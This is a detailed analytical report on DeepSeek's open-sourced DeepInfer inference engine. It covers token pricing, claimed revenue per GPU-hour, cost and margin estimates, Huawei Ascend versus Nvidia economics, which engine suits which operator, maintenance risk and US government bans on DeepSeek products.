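With the October release, DeepSeek reported that one cluster serves 155 trillion tokens a day and that revenue at off-peak prices is $38 per GPU per hour. 腾讯科技's *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账*, an analysis by Tencent's technology news service, notes that this revenue is theoretical, calculated by multiplying the number of tokens processed by DeepSeek's public API prices. The company has not fully disclosed its costs, the cluster's hardware or the share of traffic that customers pay for. Its chatbot is free, so actual income per GPU could be well below $38.

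The choice of off-peak prices works in the opposite direction, since DeepSeek charges twice as much at peak times. Franzen (2026), in an article on the model's launch for the technology site VentureBeat, lists these prices per million tokens:

| | Off-peak | Peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cached input | $0.003 | $0.006 |
| New input | $0.15 | $0.30 |
| Output | $0.60 | $1.20 |

Peak hours are 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC from Monday to Friday, which is the working day in Beijing. They make up 35 of the week's 168 hours. If traffic were the same at all hours and everyone paid list prices, revenue would be about $46 per GPU-hour.

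These prices do not seem to have changed since September. In early December, the technology blogger 大G看科技 (2026) gave them in *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* as 0.02 yuan for cached input and 1 yuan for new input. Both figures are 6.7 times the dollar figures, so they look like the same prices in yuan.

For example, an agent might send a request with 100,000 input tokens, 97,000 of them cached, and receive 1,000 output tokens. Off-peak, this costs $0.0003 for the cached input, $0.00045 for the new input and $0.0006 for the output, or about 0.13 cents in total. If none of the input were cached, the same request would cost 1.56 cents.

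### Does the 155 trillion include cached tokens?

It almost certainly does, though press reports do not quote a definition from DeepSeek. If the company's cache store serves one cluster, its size and retention times suggest that at most about 27% of the traffic is new text.

Stronger evidence came on 1 December 2026, when DeepSeek released its production code for Huawei's Ascend 950, along with figures from live service on that chip. In that service, 97.2% of the input came from the cache. 大G看科技 reports that an Ascend chip can prefill about 26,000 new tokens per second. If those are the remaining 2.8% of the input, the chip processes 26,000 / 0.028, or about 929,000, input tokens per second including cached ones. 中财网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾代码 国产算力迈入经济性时代* (2026) reports a matching prefill throughput of more than 920,000 tokens per second, including the cache. DeepSeek therefore counted cached tokens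 in December, and it probably did so in October too.

### How many GPUs are in the cluster?

The two October figures give an estimate of the cluster's size if one assumes a mix of traffic. Suppose that 95% of the tokens are cached input, 3.5% are new input and 1.5% are output. The average off-peak price per million tokens is then

0.95 × $0.003 + 0.035 × $0.15 + 0.015 × $0.60 = $0.0171.

At that price, 155 trillion tokens bring in $2.65 million a day. One GPU brings in $38 an hour, or $912 a day, so the cluster would have about 2,900 GPUs.

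The result depends heavily on the mix. The last column of the table checks each mix against the GPU benchmark speeds that 龙 attributes to DeepSeek in *DeepSeek开源推理框架，社媒测算推理毛利率或超95%*: 80,000 new input tokens or 16,000 output tokens per second on one GPU.

| Cached / new / output | Average price per million tokens | GPUs | Share of benchmark speed needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% / 15% / 5% | $0.055 | 9,300 | 96% |
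| 90% / 7% / 3% | $0.031 | 5,300 | 93% |
| 95% / 3.5% / 1.5% | $0.017 | 2,900 | 85% |
| 96.2% / 2.8% / 1% | $0.013 | 2,200 | 79% |
| 97% / 2% / 1% | $0.012 | 2,000 | 78% |

Raising the share of cached tokens from 95% to 97% cuts the estimate by almost a third. If the cached share stays at 95% but one percentage point moves from new input to output, the number of GPUs rises by a quarter.

None of these mixes needs more than the benchmark speed, so the check doesn't rule any of them out. The investment researcher Zephyr, whose estimate 龙 reports, used the mix in the last row and understood that DeepSeek reaches about 80% of benchmark speed in production. That would make the two bottom rows more likely. The fourth row uses December's cached share of 97.2% of input, but the 1% for output is still a guess. In its September launch note, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek invited enquiries from anyone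 planning a deployment with "2,000 GPUs + a storage cluster", which may or may not describe DeepSeek's own deployment.

In all of these mixes, about half or more of the revenue comes from output, even though output is at most 5% of the tokens. 大G看科技 calculates that cached text brings in 41% of the Ascend revenue and new text 59%, but these are shares of input revenue only, because the calculation leaves out output tokens.

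### From GPU rent to cost per token

An operator can calculate the cost of GPU time from the rent and the throughput:

cost per million tokens = hourly GPU price × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × tokens per second per GPU).

At $4 an hour and 10,000 tokens per second, a million tokens cost $0.111. An engine with 4% more throughput reduces this to $0.107. SGLang's best-case lead in prefill is about 4%, so it would save an operator less than half a cent per million tokens in this example.

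The number of simultaneous requests makes a much larger difference. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* contains decode speeds for DeepInfer on Nvidia's B200, which the author read off charts in DeepSeek's repository. DeepSeek measured them with the experts spread over 64 chips, a context of about 130,000 tokens, three drafted tokens per step and an acceptance rate of 75%. At an assumed rent of $4 an hour, they give these costs:

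| Requests per GPU | Output tokens per second per GPU | Tokens per second for each user | GPU cost per million output tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 2,900 | 363 | $0.383 |
| 32 | 10,500 | 328 | $0.106 |
| 64 | 17,900 | 280 | $0.062 |
| 256 | 27,600 | 108 | $0.040 |

On the same engine and chip, each token costs more than nine times as much to serve with eight requests at once as with 256. Most of the saving comes from going from eight requests to 32, which cuts the cost by 72% and slows each user by only about a tenth. An operator with too few customers to fill the batches will pay far more per token than DeepSeek does, whichever engine it uses.

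Prefill is cheaper. The B200 processed at least 79,500 new tokens per second in DeepSeek's charts, which comes to at most $0.014 per million. The GPU time for the agent's request above costs about 0.01 cents with 64 requests per GPU during decode, compared with DeepSeek's off-peak price of 0.13 cents.

Without a cache, the GPU would have to prefill all 100,000 tokens, which would cost about 0.146 cents in GPU time. That is 14 times as much as with the cache, and slightly more than DeepSeek charges for the request. So for agents, an engine that is a few percent slower but has most of the text cached is far cheaper than a faster one that has to prefill everything again. DeepInfer is at a disadvantage here because it comes without DeepSeek's cache store.

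### How much of the $38 is profit?

Zephyr subtracted rents of $1.50 to $6 an hour from the $38 and arrived at a gross margin of 84% to 96%. 龙 notes that renting a top GPU outside China usually costs $2 to $4 an hour. The margin is the price of the tokens minus GPU rent alone, so it leaves out salaries, long-distance network connections and the cost of training the model.

Rents also vary by country. 中财网 reports a monthly rent of 335,000 yuan for a B200 server in China. If the server has eight GPUs, that is 58 yuan per GPU-hour, or about $8.70 at the exchange rate implied by DeepSeek's two price lists. At that rent, the same calculation gives a margin of 77%.

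Zephyr also wrote that DeepSeek's results crushed the published performance of Nvidia, SGLang and vLLM. That may have been true of the figures published until then, but within four days SGLang's developers reported slightly higher speeds than DeepInfer's. A high margin mostly reflects an efficient model, a very high cached share and DeepSeek's prices, so it isn't evidence that DeepInfer is cheaper than its rivals. An operator with another engine could benefit from at least the efficient model.

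### Revenue on Huawei's chips

DeepSeek's December figures give hourly revenue of 117.9 yuan for each Ascend 950DT and 318.1 yuan for a competing chip it did not name. 财新网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026) confirms that the calculation uses off-peak API prices. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, infers from DeepSeek's hardware requirements that the unnamed chip is Nvidia's B200 or GB200.

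The Ascend data come from only two hours of traffic on 1 December, on one type of machine, and the calculation assumes an 80% load. The average input was 98,000 tokens. Half of the requests received their first token within 277 milliseconds, and each user then got 138 tokens per second. The 318.1 yuan for the rival chip is about $48, a quarter more than October's $38. The reports do not explain the gap, but a different mix of traffic or a different load could.

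The 117.9 yuan is revenue, so the Ascend earns 37% as much as the B200 and is the better purchase only if it costs less than 37% as much to own and run. 中财网 mistakenly describes the figure as a cost and concludes that the Ascend costs 37% as much as the B200.

Serving on Ascend may well be cheaper than on the B200 in China. 中财网 gives a monthly rent of 90,000 yuan for an Ascend 950DT server, or 27% of the rent for the B200 server. If both servers have the same number of chips, the Ascend brings in about 38% more revenue per yuan of rent. 钛媒体 puts its decode throughput at 36% of the B200's with 256 requests per chip and 93% with eight. Both are above 27%, so Ascend's output tokens would be cheaper at either load, though with 256 requests each user would receive only 39 tokens per second, compared with 108 on the B200. The rents may be unreliable because they come from a short market report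 that confused revenue with cost.

### The disclosure of early 2025

DeepSeek had published a similar calculation in early 2025, for the system that served its V3 and R1 models. According to the news site The Decoder, the company used an average of 226.75 servers with eight Nvidia H800 GPUs each and assumed a rent of $2 per GPU-hour:

226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072 a day.

The software developer Schmalbach gives the theoretical revenue as $562,027 a day and the margin as 545%, which is profit divided by cost. As a share of revenue, which is how Zephyr calculated the 2026 margin, it is 84.5%. DeepSeek calculated the revenue as if it had billed every token at R1's prices, although part of the traffic went to the cheaper V3 and part was free.

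Revenue per GPU-hour was about $12.90 in that calculation, roughly a third of the $38 in 2026. The price per million output tokens fell from $2.19 for R1 to $0.60 for V4.1-Flash, so each GPU had to process many more tokens to earn more. In 2025 an H800 produced about 1,850 output tokens per second, and at $2 an hour a million of them cost $0.30 to produce. At the benchmark speed of 16,000 per second and $4 an hour, a million tokens from V4.1-Flash cost $0.07.

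DeepInfer accounts for only part of this. The chips are newer, and V4.1-Flash activates 16 billion parameters per output token, where R1 activated 37 billion. By DeepSeek's account, only 56% of the input came from the cache in 2025. The 2025 document did include a cost, but it was based on an assumed rent. The reports on the 2026 figures include no comparable cost from DeepSeek.

### Do the GPUs pay for themselves in ten months?

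Some commentary on DeepInfer claims that the GPUs recover their cost in ten months, but the origin of this claim is hard to trace. The closest published estimate comes from the research firm Bernstein. 快科技's *CUDA护城河被华为+DeepSeek干掉一半* (2026) reports that Bernstein expects an Ascend 950 cluster to recover its cost in 11.4 months at 60% utilization, and a GB200 cluster in China to need about 18. Bernstein assumes that a GB200 costs three times as much in China as in the United States. If the total investment in the GB200 cluster fell to a third and nothing else changed, 18 months would become six, so the Ascend's advantage depends on the Chinese mark-up.

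The cost of an entire data centre gives a rough test of the ten-month claim. According to 财联社's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026), Bernstein estimates that building one gigawatt of capacity costs $34.6 to $39.5 billion, depending on the chips. If each GPU, with its share of the servers, network and cooling, draws 2 kilowatts, a gigawatt supplies 500,000 GPUs at $69,000 to $79,000 each. To recover that cost in ten months, or about 7,300 hours, each GPU would have to earn around $10 an hour after running costs, a little over a quarter of the $38.

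Ten months is therefore possible for a company with DeepSeek's traffic and efficiency that buys at international prices. But a calculation that simply divides the price of a GPU by $38 an hour omits several costs:

- Unsold capacity. 腾讯科技 gives an example in which a GPU costs $10 an hour to own and run. The operator breaks even when customers pay for 26.3% of the possible $38. At 50%, it keeps $9 an hour.
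- Storage. At an assumed $200 per terabyte, the drives alone for DeepSeek's 100-PiB cache store would cost around $22 million, or almost $8,000 per GPU in a cluster of 2,900.
- Interest and depreciation. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out GPUs, had revenue of $2.575 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Depreciation and amortization took $1.393 billion and net interest $640 million. It made a net loss of $626 million, although its revenue had more than doubled in a year.
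- Research and staff. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $8.3 billion on computing for research and development in 2025 and $8 billion on inference. A company that serves somebody else's open model avoids most of the research bill but still needs engineers.

Electricity matters less, since drawing 2 kilowatts costs 20 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Falling token prices are a greater risk to the investment, because a competitor that halves its price can force others to do the same long before the GPUs wear out.

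### Published costs for the other engines

Independent cost figures exist for vLLM and SGLang, but they are for V4-Pro, which is larger than V4.1-Flash. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* combines measured speeds with a cost model from July 2026. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, at what appears to be 200 tokens per second for each user, it gives these costs per million tokens:

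| Chip | Software | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B300 | SGLang | $1.41 |
| GB300 | SGLang with Dynamo | $2.10 |
| B200 | vLLM | about $2.14 |
| GB200 | SGLang with Dynamo | $5.92 |

The vLLM figure is derived from SemiAnalysis' statement that the B300 is 34% cheaper. Because vLLM appears on only one chip and SGLang on the others, the table does not show which engine costs less. SGLang has both the lowest and the highest cost, so cost at this speed depends heavily on the hardware and set-up. In AgentX, the B200, B300 and GB300 could not reach this speed, and SemiAnalysis has no data for the GB200. Slower service would be cheaper, since SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* treats throughput per GPU as the main influence on cost per token.

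The DeepInfer costs calculated above do not belong in this table because they are for a smaller model, cover only decode and assume a flat rent. A fair comparison would run V4.1-Flash in each engine on the same chips, replay the same requests at the same speed per user, and include the cost of storage and servers as well as GPUs.

### Will the release lower costs and energy use?

DeepSeek says it wants to help developers and companies reduce computing costs and energy use. In its announcement, as quoted by Global Times, it promises to "reduce energy waste across society". 刘 (2026), in *一张卡每小时收入38美元！DeepSeek开源推理框架并披露账本*, replies that savings depend on an operator's hardware, workload and skill, and that companies still have to pay for integration and maintenance.

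Operators already running V4.1-Flash on an up-to-date version of vLLM or SGLang would save little by switching to DeepInfer, because those engines are about as fast. Writing a server and a cache system could cost more than a gain of a few percent would save. Operators in China have more to gain from the Ascend code, if the rents above are right and they previously had no efficient way to run the model on Huawei's chips.

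The larger benefit may be indirect, because developers of other engines can copy DeepInfer's methods and measure their own work against it, and their improvements then reach users who never install DeepInfer. This had already happened with DeepSeek's earlier libraries, which vLLM and SGLang adopted. It is difficult to estimate how much the October release added, since both teams already had most of the same techniques.

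Energy per token is power divided by throughput. A GPU that draws 2 kilowatts and produces 10,000 tokens per second uses 0.2 joules per token, or about 0.056 kilowatt-hours per million tokens. Raising throughput by 4% at the same power cuts energy per token by just under 4%. Fuller batches and a higher share of cached tokens would save much more energy.

Total energy use could still rise, because cheaper tokens encourage people to use more of them. 腾讯科技 warns that heavier use can increase total inference spending even when each token costs less, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's inference spending rose from $1.8 billion in 2024 to $8 billion in 2025. DeepSeek's claim is plausible for the energy used per answer, but the reports on its releases contain no power measurements for Nvidia's or Huawei's chips.

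## Who is DeepInfer for, and when is another engine the better choice?

DeepInfer is the best choice for operators who want to run V4.1-Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950, and a reasonable one for offline jobs that need repeatable results on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Most others are better off with vLLM or SGLang, which are about as fast on this model and include a server for live requests.

DeepSeek's announcement offers DeepInfer to developers and organizations that build private or public clouds, DoNews reports in *DeepSeek 宣布将内部推理框架 DeepInfer 开源* (2026). Few of them will have enough hardware to get the full benefit. The smallest deployment DeepSeek describes as efficient has 64 GPUs for prefill and another 64 for decode, according to Riley.

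### How much traffic 128 GPUs need

At $4 per GPU-hour, 128 GPUs cost $512 an hour, or about $4.5 million a year. DeepSeek's benchmark charts for the B200 give an idea of the traffic that would keep them busy. One GPU prefills at least 79,500 new tokens per second, or generates 27,600 with 256 requests at once. Take an agent's request with 97,000 cached input tokens, 3,000 new ones and 1,000 output tokens:

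- Prefill: 64 × 79,500 / 3,000 ≈ 1,700 requests per second
- Decode: 64 × 27,600 / 1,000 ≈ 1,770 requests per second

The two halves match closely, which may be why DeepSeek suggests equal numbers. If every agent sends a request every 30 seconds, the deployment can serve about 51,000 agents at once. A company with 1,000 active agents would use 2% of its capacity.

The right balance of prefill and decode GPUs depends on the cache. If an operator had to prefill all 100,000 input tokens of each request, the same 64 prefill GPUs could handle only 51 requests per second, and the decode GPUs would be almost idle. An operator who builds the server that DeepInfer lacks, but no cache store, would need a much higher ratio of prefill to decode GPUs.

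The decode half is hard to shrink because 64 chips is the minimum in DeepSeek's range for one expert group. Prefill groups have only two to eight chips each, so an operator with little new text to process could probably start with fewer than 64 chips for prefill. DeepInfer can also run on much less hardware than DeepSeek recommends. The weights take 511 GB, which fits on one server with eight Blackwell GPUs, but each token would cost more.

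Large groups also depend on fast links between the chips. LMSYS compared groups of 16 and 32 Nvidia H20 GPUs running V4-Pro on ordinary eight-GPU servers. With 16 or 32 requests per GPU, the smaller group had roughly 4% to 20% more throughput per GPU, because more of the traffic stayed inside each server. But the larger group could hold twice as many long conversations per GPU. For an operator without DeepSeek's supernodes, 64 chips may not work better than 16.

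### A team with eight H200s

vLLM is the better choice for this team. DeepInfer does not officially support Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H200. vLLM supports V4.1-Flash in its regular releases, and its recipe for the model covers the H200. SGLang so far offers only a preview image for the model.

The team can run one copy of the model on all eight GPUs, or two copies on four GPUs each with the lookup tables in ordinary memory. With two copies, one can keep running while the team upgrades the other, but each conversation has to return to the copy that holds its cache. By vLLM's figures, four H200s can hold the cache for about 20 million tokens, or 200 conversations of 100,000 tokens each. The draft model for speculative decoding takes some of that space, so the team may have to limit the maximum context, as Artificial Analysis did.

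Prefill is likely to be the bottleneck. *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache* gives a figure of 60.8 microseconds per token for an H200 node. At that rate, 3,000 new tokens take about 0.2 seconds and 100,000 take at least six seconds. Keeping old conversations in the server's ordinary memory is therefore worthwhile, and vLLM 0.31.0 fixes a bug in that feature.

The larger V4-Pro would be a poor fit for this server if several people need long contexts. LMSYS ran it on a single server with eight H20s, each with as much memory as an H200. One user received up to 271 tokens per second, but with a million-token context the server had room for only one request.

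### A cloud provider with GB300 racks

A provider that sells access to V4.1-Flash should start with vLLM or SGLang, even though it has the hardware DeepInfer needs. DeepSeek's smallest efficient deployment takes up most of two GB300 racks, which hold 72 GPUs each. vLLM's recipe uses four GPUs for prefill and 16 for decode, so three such units fit in one rack. The provider can add capacity 20 GPUs at a time or move a unit to another model when demand changes.

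SGLang is worth testing first if customers mostly want V4.1-Flash, because SGLang's developers measured slightly higher speeds than DeepInfer's on these GPUs. vLLM is the safer starting point for a provider that wants to avoid preview software. Both can work with Dynamo and existing cache stores.

DeepInfer would have to be clearly faster to justify the extra work. Suppose building and maintaining the missing parts takes ten engineers who cost $400,000 a year each, or $4 million a year. If 128 GPUs rent for $4.5 million a year, a 10% gain in throughput would be worth about $450,000 a year. With 2,000 GPUs, the annual rent is $70 million, and a 6% gain would just cover the engineers. The October comparisons show no such gain over SGLang.

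Reproducible output could change the decision. A provider whose customers must get identical answers from V4.1-Flash every time currently has no other documented choice.

### An operator of Ascend 950 chips

DeepInfer is the better choice for running V4.1-Flash on the Ascend 950. Neither vLLM's nor SGLang's recipe for the model covers that chip, and DeepSeek has run its own public service on it. Over two hours of live traffic in December, DeepSeek measured 138 tokens per second for each user. Although this is DeepSeek's own measurement, it is better evidence than a compatibility list.

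The operator still has to supply the parts that DeepSeek did not release. The cache store matters most, since 97.2% of the input in those two hours came from the cache. A cautious operator could begin with offline jobs, which need neither a server nor a large store, while engineers build the rest. Reproducible output is not available on this chip.

Operators with Huawei's older A2 and A3 chips have better options than DeepInfer. SGLang supports V4-Flash and several other model families on those chips, and vLLM has an Ascend plug-in. The plug-in may eventually run V4.1-Flash on the Ascend 950, and DeepSeek's published code should make that easier.

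### A research group with large offline batches

DeepInfer has no server, but a group that only processes prepared prompts doesn't need one. vLLM also has an offline mode, and it runs on more chips and with many more models. DeepInfer is the better choice if the group has Blackwell GPUs, wants V4.1-Flash in particular and needs to repeat its results exactly, but otherwise vLLM is easier.

Speed should hardly affect the choice. Suppose the group wants to label a million documents of 2,000 tokens each, with answers of 200 tokens. At DeepSeek's benchmark speeds, prefill would take 7 GPU-hours and decode would take 2. DeepSeek measured decode across 64 chips, so a single server will probably be slower. At half the speed in both stages, the job would take 18 GPU-hours, which is a little over two hours on eight GPUs and costs $72 at $4 an hour. An engine that is 5% faster would save less than $4,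 so the group would lose money if installing it took a researcher an extra day.

Exact repetition is more useful. Suppose the group changes one sentence in its instructions and 1% of the labels change. If both runs use a batch-invariant engine and the same weights, the group can attribute those changes to the new sentence rather than to rounding.

### A company with many models on Nvidia hardware

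*Choosing the right inference framework*, a handbook from Modular, which has its own engine, treats the engine as something to choose after the model. But choosing DeepInfer also determines the model, so it can't serve as a company's general platform.

vLLM is the best default here because it had the most guides among the three engines in Nvidia's July list, and its users can expect new models to work soon after release. Running one engine for everything also means one set of settings to learn and one upgrade to test. The company can still make exceptions for its busiest models. SGLang may be faster for some of them, and TensorRT-LLM is worth testing on a model that Nvidia has tuned, especially for large overnight batches.

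Adding a second engine for one model makes sense only if it saves more than it costs to maintain. If a company spreads ten models over 80 GPUs, each model uses eight on average, which rent for about $280,000 a year. A second engine that runs one of those models 10% faster saves about $28,000 a year, less than the cost of having an engineer maintain it for two months. If one model uses half the GPUs, the same speedup saves about $140,000 a year.

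The company could run DeepInfer alongside the other engines if its V4.1-Flash deployment grew to more than a hundred GPUs. It would then face the same costs as the cloud provider, so it has little reason to plan for this now.

### Taking code from DeepInfer

Engine developers may get more use out of DeepInfer than operators do. The vLLM and SGLang teams first used it publicly as a baseline in comparisons they published the week of its release. Neither team seems to have published an account of code it has taken from DeepInfer since October. Both engines already ran V4.1-Flash with DSpark before the release, so the teams had little urgent need for DeepInfer's code.

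In 2025, an experienced team could match the performance of DeepSeek's engine without using it, because fast kernels and a good description of the system were enough. DeepSeek published its libraries in late February and described how its service worked. Ten weeks later, LMSYS reported that SGLang matched the performance of DeepSeek's system for V3 and R1. The test used 12 servers with eight H100s each and prompts of 2,000 tokens, and each server processed 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens per second.

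The DeepInfer code most useful to other engines is probably the code for features they still lack. SGLang rejects its deterministic mode for V4.1-Flash, and vLLM's developers have not tested theirs with that model, so both teams could learn from DeepInfer's batch-invariant kernels. The Ascend code may also be useful. Kernels are fairly easy to move between engines because they take in numbers and return numbers. Scheduling rules, such as the vote between prefill and decode, depend on the engine's internal records and are usually easier to rewrite than to copy.

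The Apache 2.0 licence permits all of this, including in commercial products. Developers who pass the code on must include the licence, keep existing copyright notices and mark the files they changed. The licence also grants rights to any patents that a contributor's code necessarily uses, but anyone who sues claiming that the software infringes a patent loses those rights.

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a finished server for DeepInfer, but a simple one looks feasible. Early versions of vLLM wrapped `LLMEngine` in a loop that ran its steps and added new requests between them. DeepInfer's central class has the same name and comes from the same code, so a similar wrapper might work. On a group of 64 chips, however, it would have to distribute requests across 64 replicas and keep them evenly loaded, which is much harder than connecting one engine to the web. Porting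 a few DeepInfer kernels to vLLM, which already has a server and load balancing, could be less work than building both for DeepInfer.

### Will DeepSeek maintain it?

Global Times reports that DeepSeek has promised to publish the code for its future models in DeepInfer, along with later performance improvements. The company will probably do at least some of this, because it needs the engine for its own service and will maintain it anyway. It also published the production code for Ascend in December, six weeks after the release.

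DeepSeek's record also gives reason for caution. In April 2025, the company said it would contribute its engine to the open-source community, but that it was too small to maintain a large project. It took another eighteen months to release DeepInfer, which still lacks the company's cache management and load-balancing code. The new promise is easier to keep because it covers only DeepSeek's own models, but press reports mention no commitment to answer questions, accept outside contributions or fix bugs by a certain date.

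DeepInfer could also be a problem for operators who want to keep running older models. It launched without support for V4-Flash, which was only six months old. Users often have prompts and tests that depend on a model's exact behaviour, so they may want to keep it longer than DeepSeek supports it. If DeepSeek drops V4.1-Flash as quickly, an operator who wants to keep it will have to stay on an old version of the engine and adapt that version to new chips and drivers.

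The other engines depend less on one company's plans. vLLM has hundreds of contributors, companies back both vLLM and SGLang, and Nvidia has an interest in maintaining TensorRT-LLM. Operators can also hire people who already know these engines, while few engineers outside DeepSeek know DeepInfer well.

Operators can limit the maintenance risk by using a standard request format in their applications, so that they can switch from DeepInfer to vLLM or SGLang with the same weights. They should test the switch in advance, because the engines have different default settings for reasoning. The risk is greatest on the Ascend 950, DeepInfer's strongest use case, because there is no documented alternative engine for it.

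### Do government bans cover DeepInfer?

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. It published the order on 20 October 2026, the day DeepSeek released DeepInfer, but had issued it months earlier. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) dates the order to 24 July. Nagle's *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026) also places it in July, but Johnson's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) mentions 26 June.

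The order almost certainly covers DeepInfer, though DHS can't have had it in mind. The order applies to DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products. One of the company names in the document is Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Basic Technology Research Co., according to The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), a machine-written analysis. Riley gives the same name for the company that released DeepInfer. It makes little difference that the software is free, because agencies must remove DeepSeek's products as well as stop buying them.

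Switching to vLLM would not help an agency that wants V4.1-Flash, because DeepSeek also made the model. Bot Mutiny quotes the order as also covering "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The Stochastic Parrot found that the order neither defines "implementations" nor mentions weights. On a very broad reading, the phrase could include vLLM and SGLang, which contain code from DeepSeek's libraries. DHS probably did not intend this, since most of the risks it lists concern personal data and prompts that reach servers in China. Even so, a supplier to these agencies should get legal advice before relying on the narrower reading.

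Agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to request an exception. If that period began on 24 July, it ended four weeks before the public could read the order, and Bot Mutiny notes that the published notice gives no method for counting it. The order excludes national security systems. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that the Defense Department can issue its own orders for defence agencies, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence can do so for intelligence agencies.

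Contractors face the most uncertainty. According to the National Law Review, the first order under the same law, against the software company Acronis AG, left them unsure what counted as prohibited "use". The publication advised them to find out whether an order applies to their contracts and then check whether they sell or use the products it names. For DeepSeek, they would also have to check for models and engines inside other companies' products. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls tracking these a major challenge.

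Udinmwen reports that the order does not apply to private companies or personal use. A company that runs DeepInfer on its own chips also avoids the main risk DHS describes, because its users' prompts do not go to DeepSeek. The company can read the engine's code and block its servers' outgoing connections to make sure.

Some American states have their own rules. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes a state executive order that bans "DeepSeek's AI" on government-issued devices, on equipment the state owns or leases to contractors, and on state wireless networks. Running V4.1-Flash on such equipment would very likely break that order, whichever engine is used. It is less clear whether installing DeepInfer without the model would break it, but DeepInfer would be of little use there because it runs no other model.
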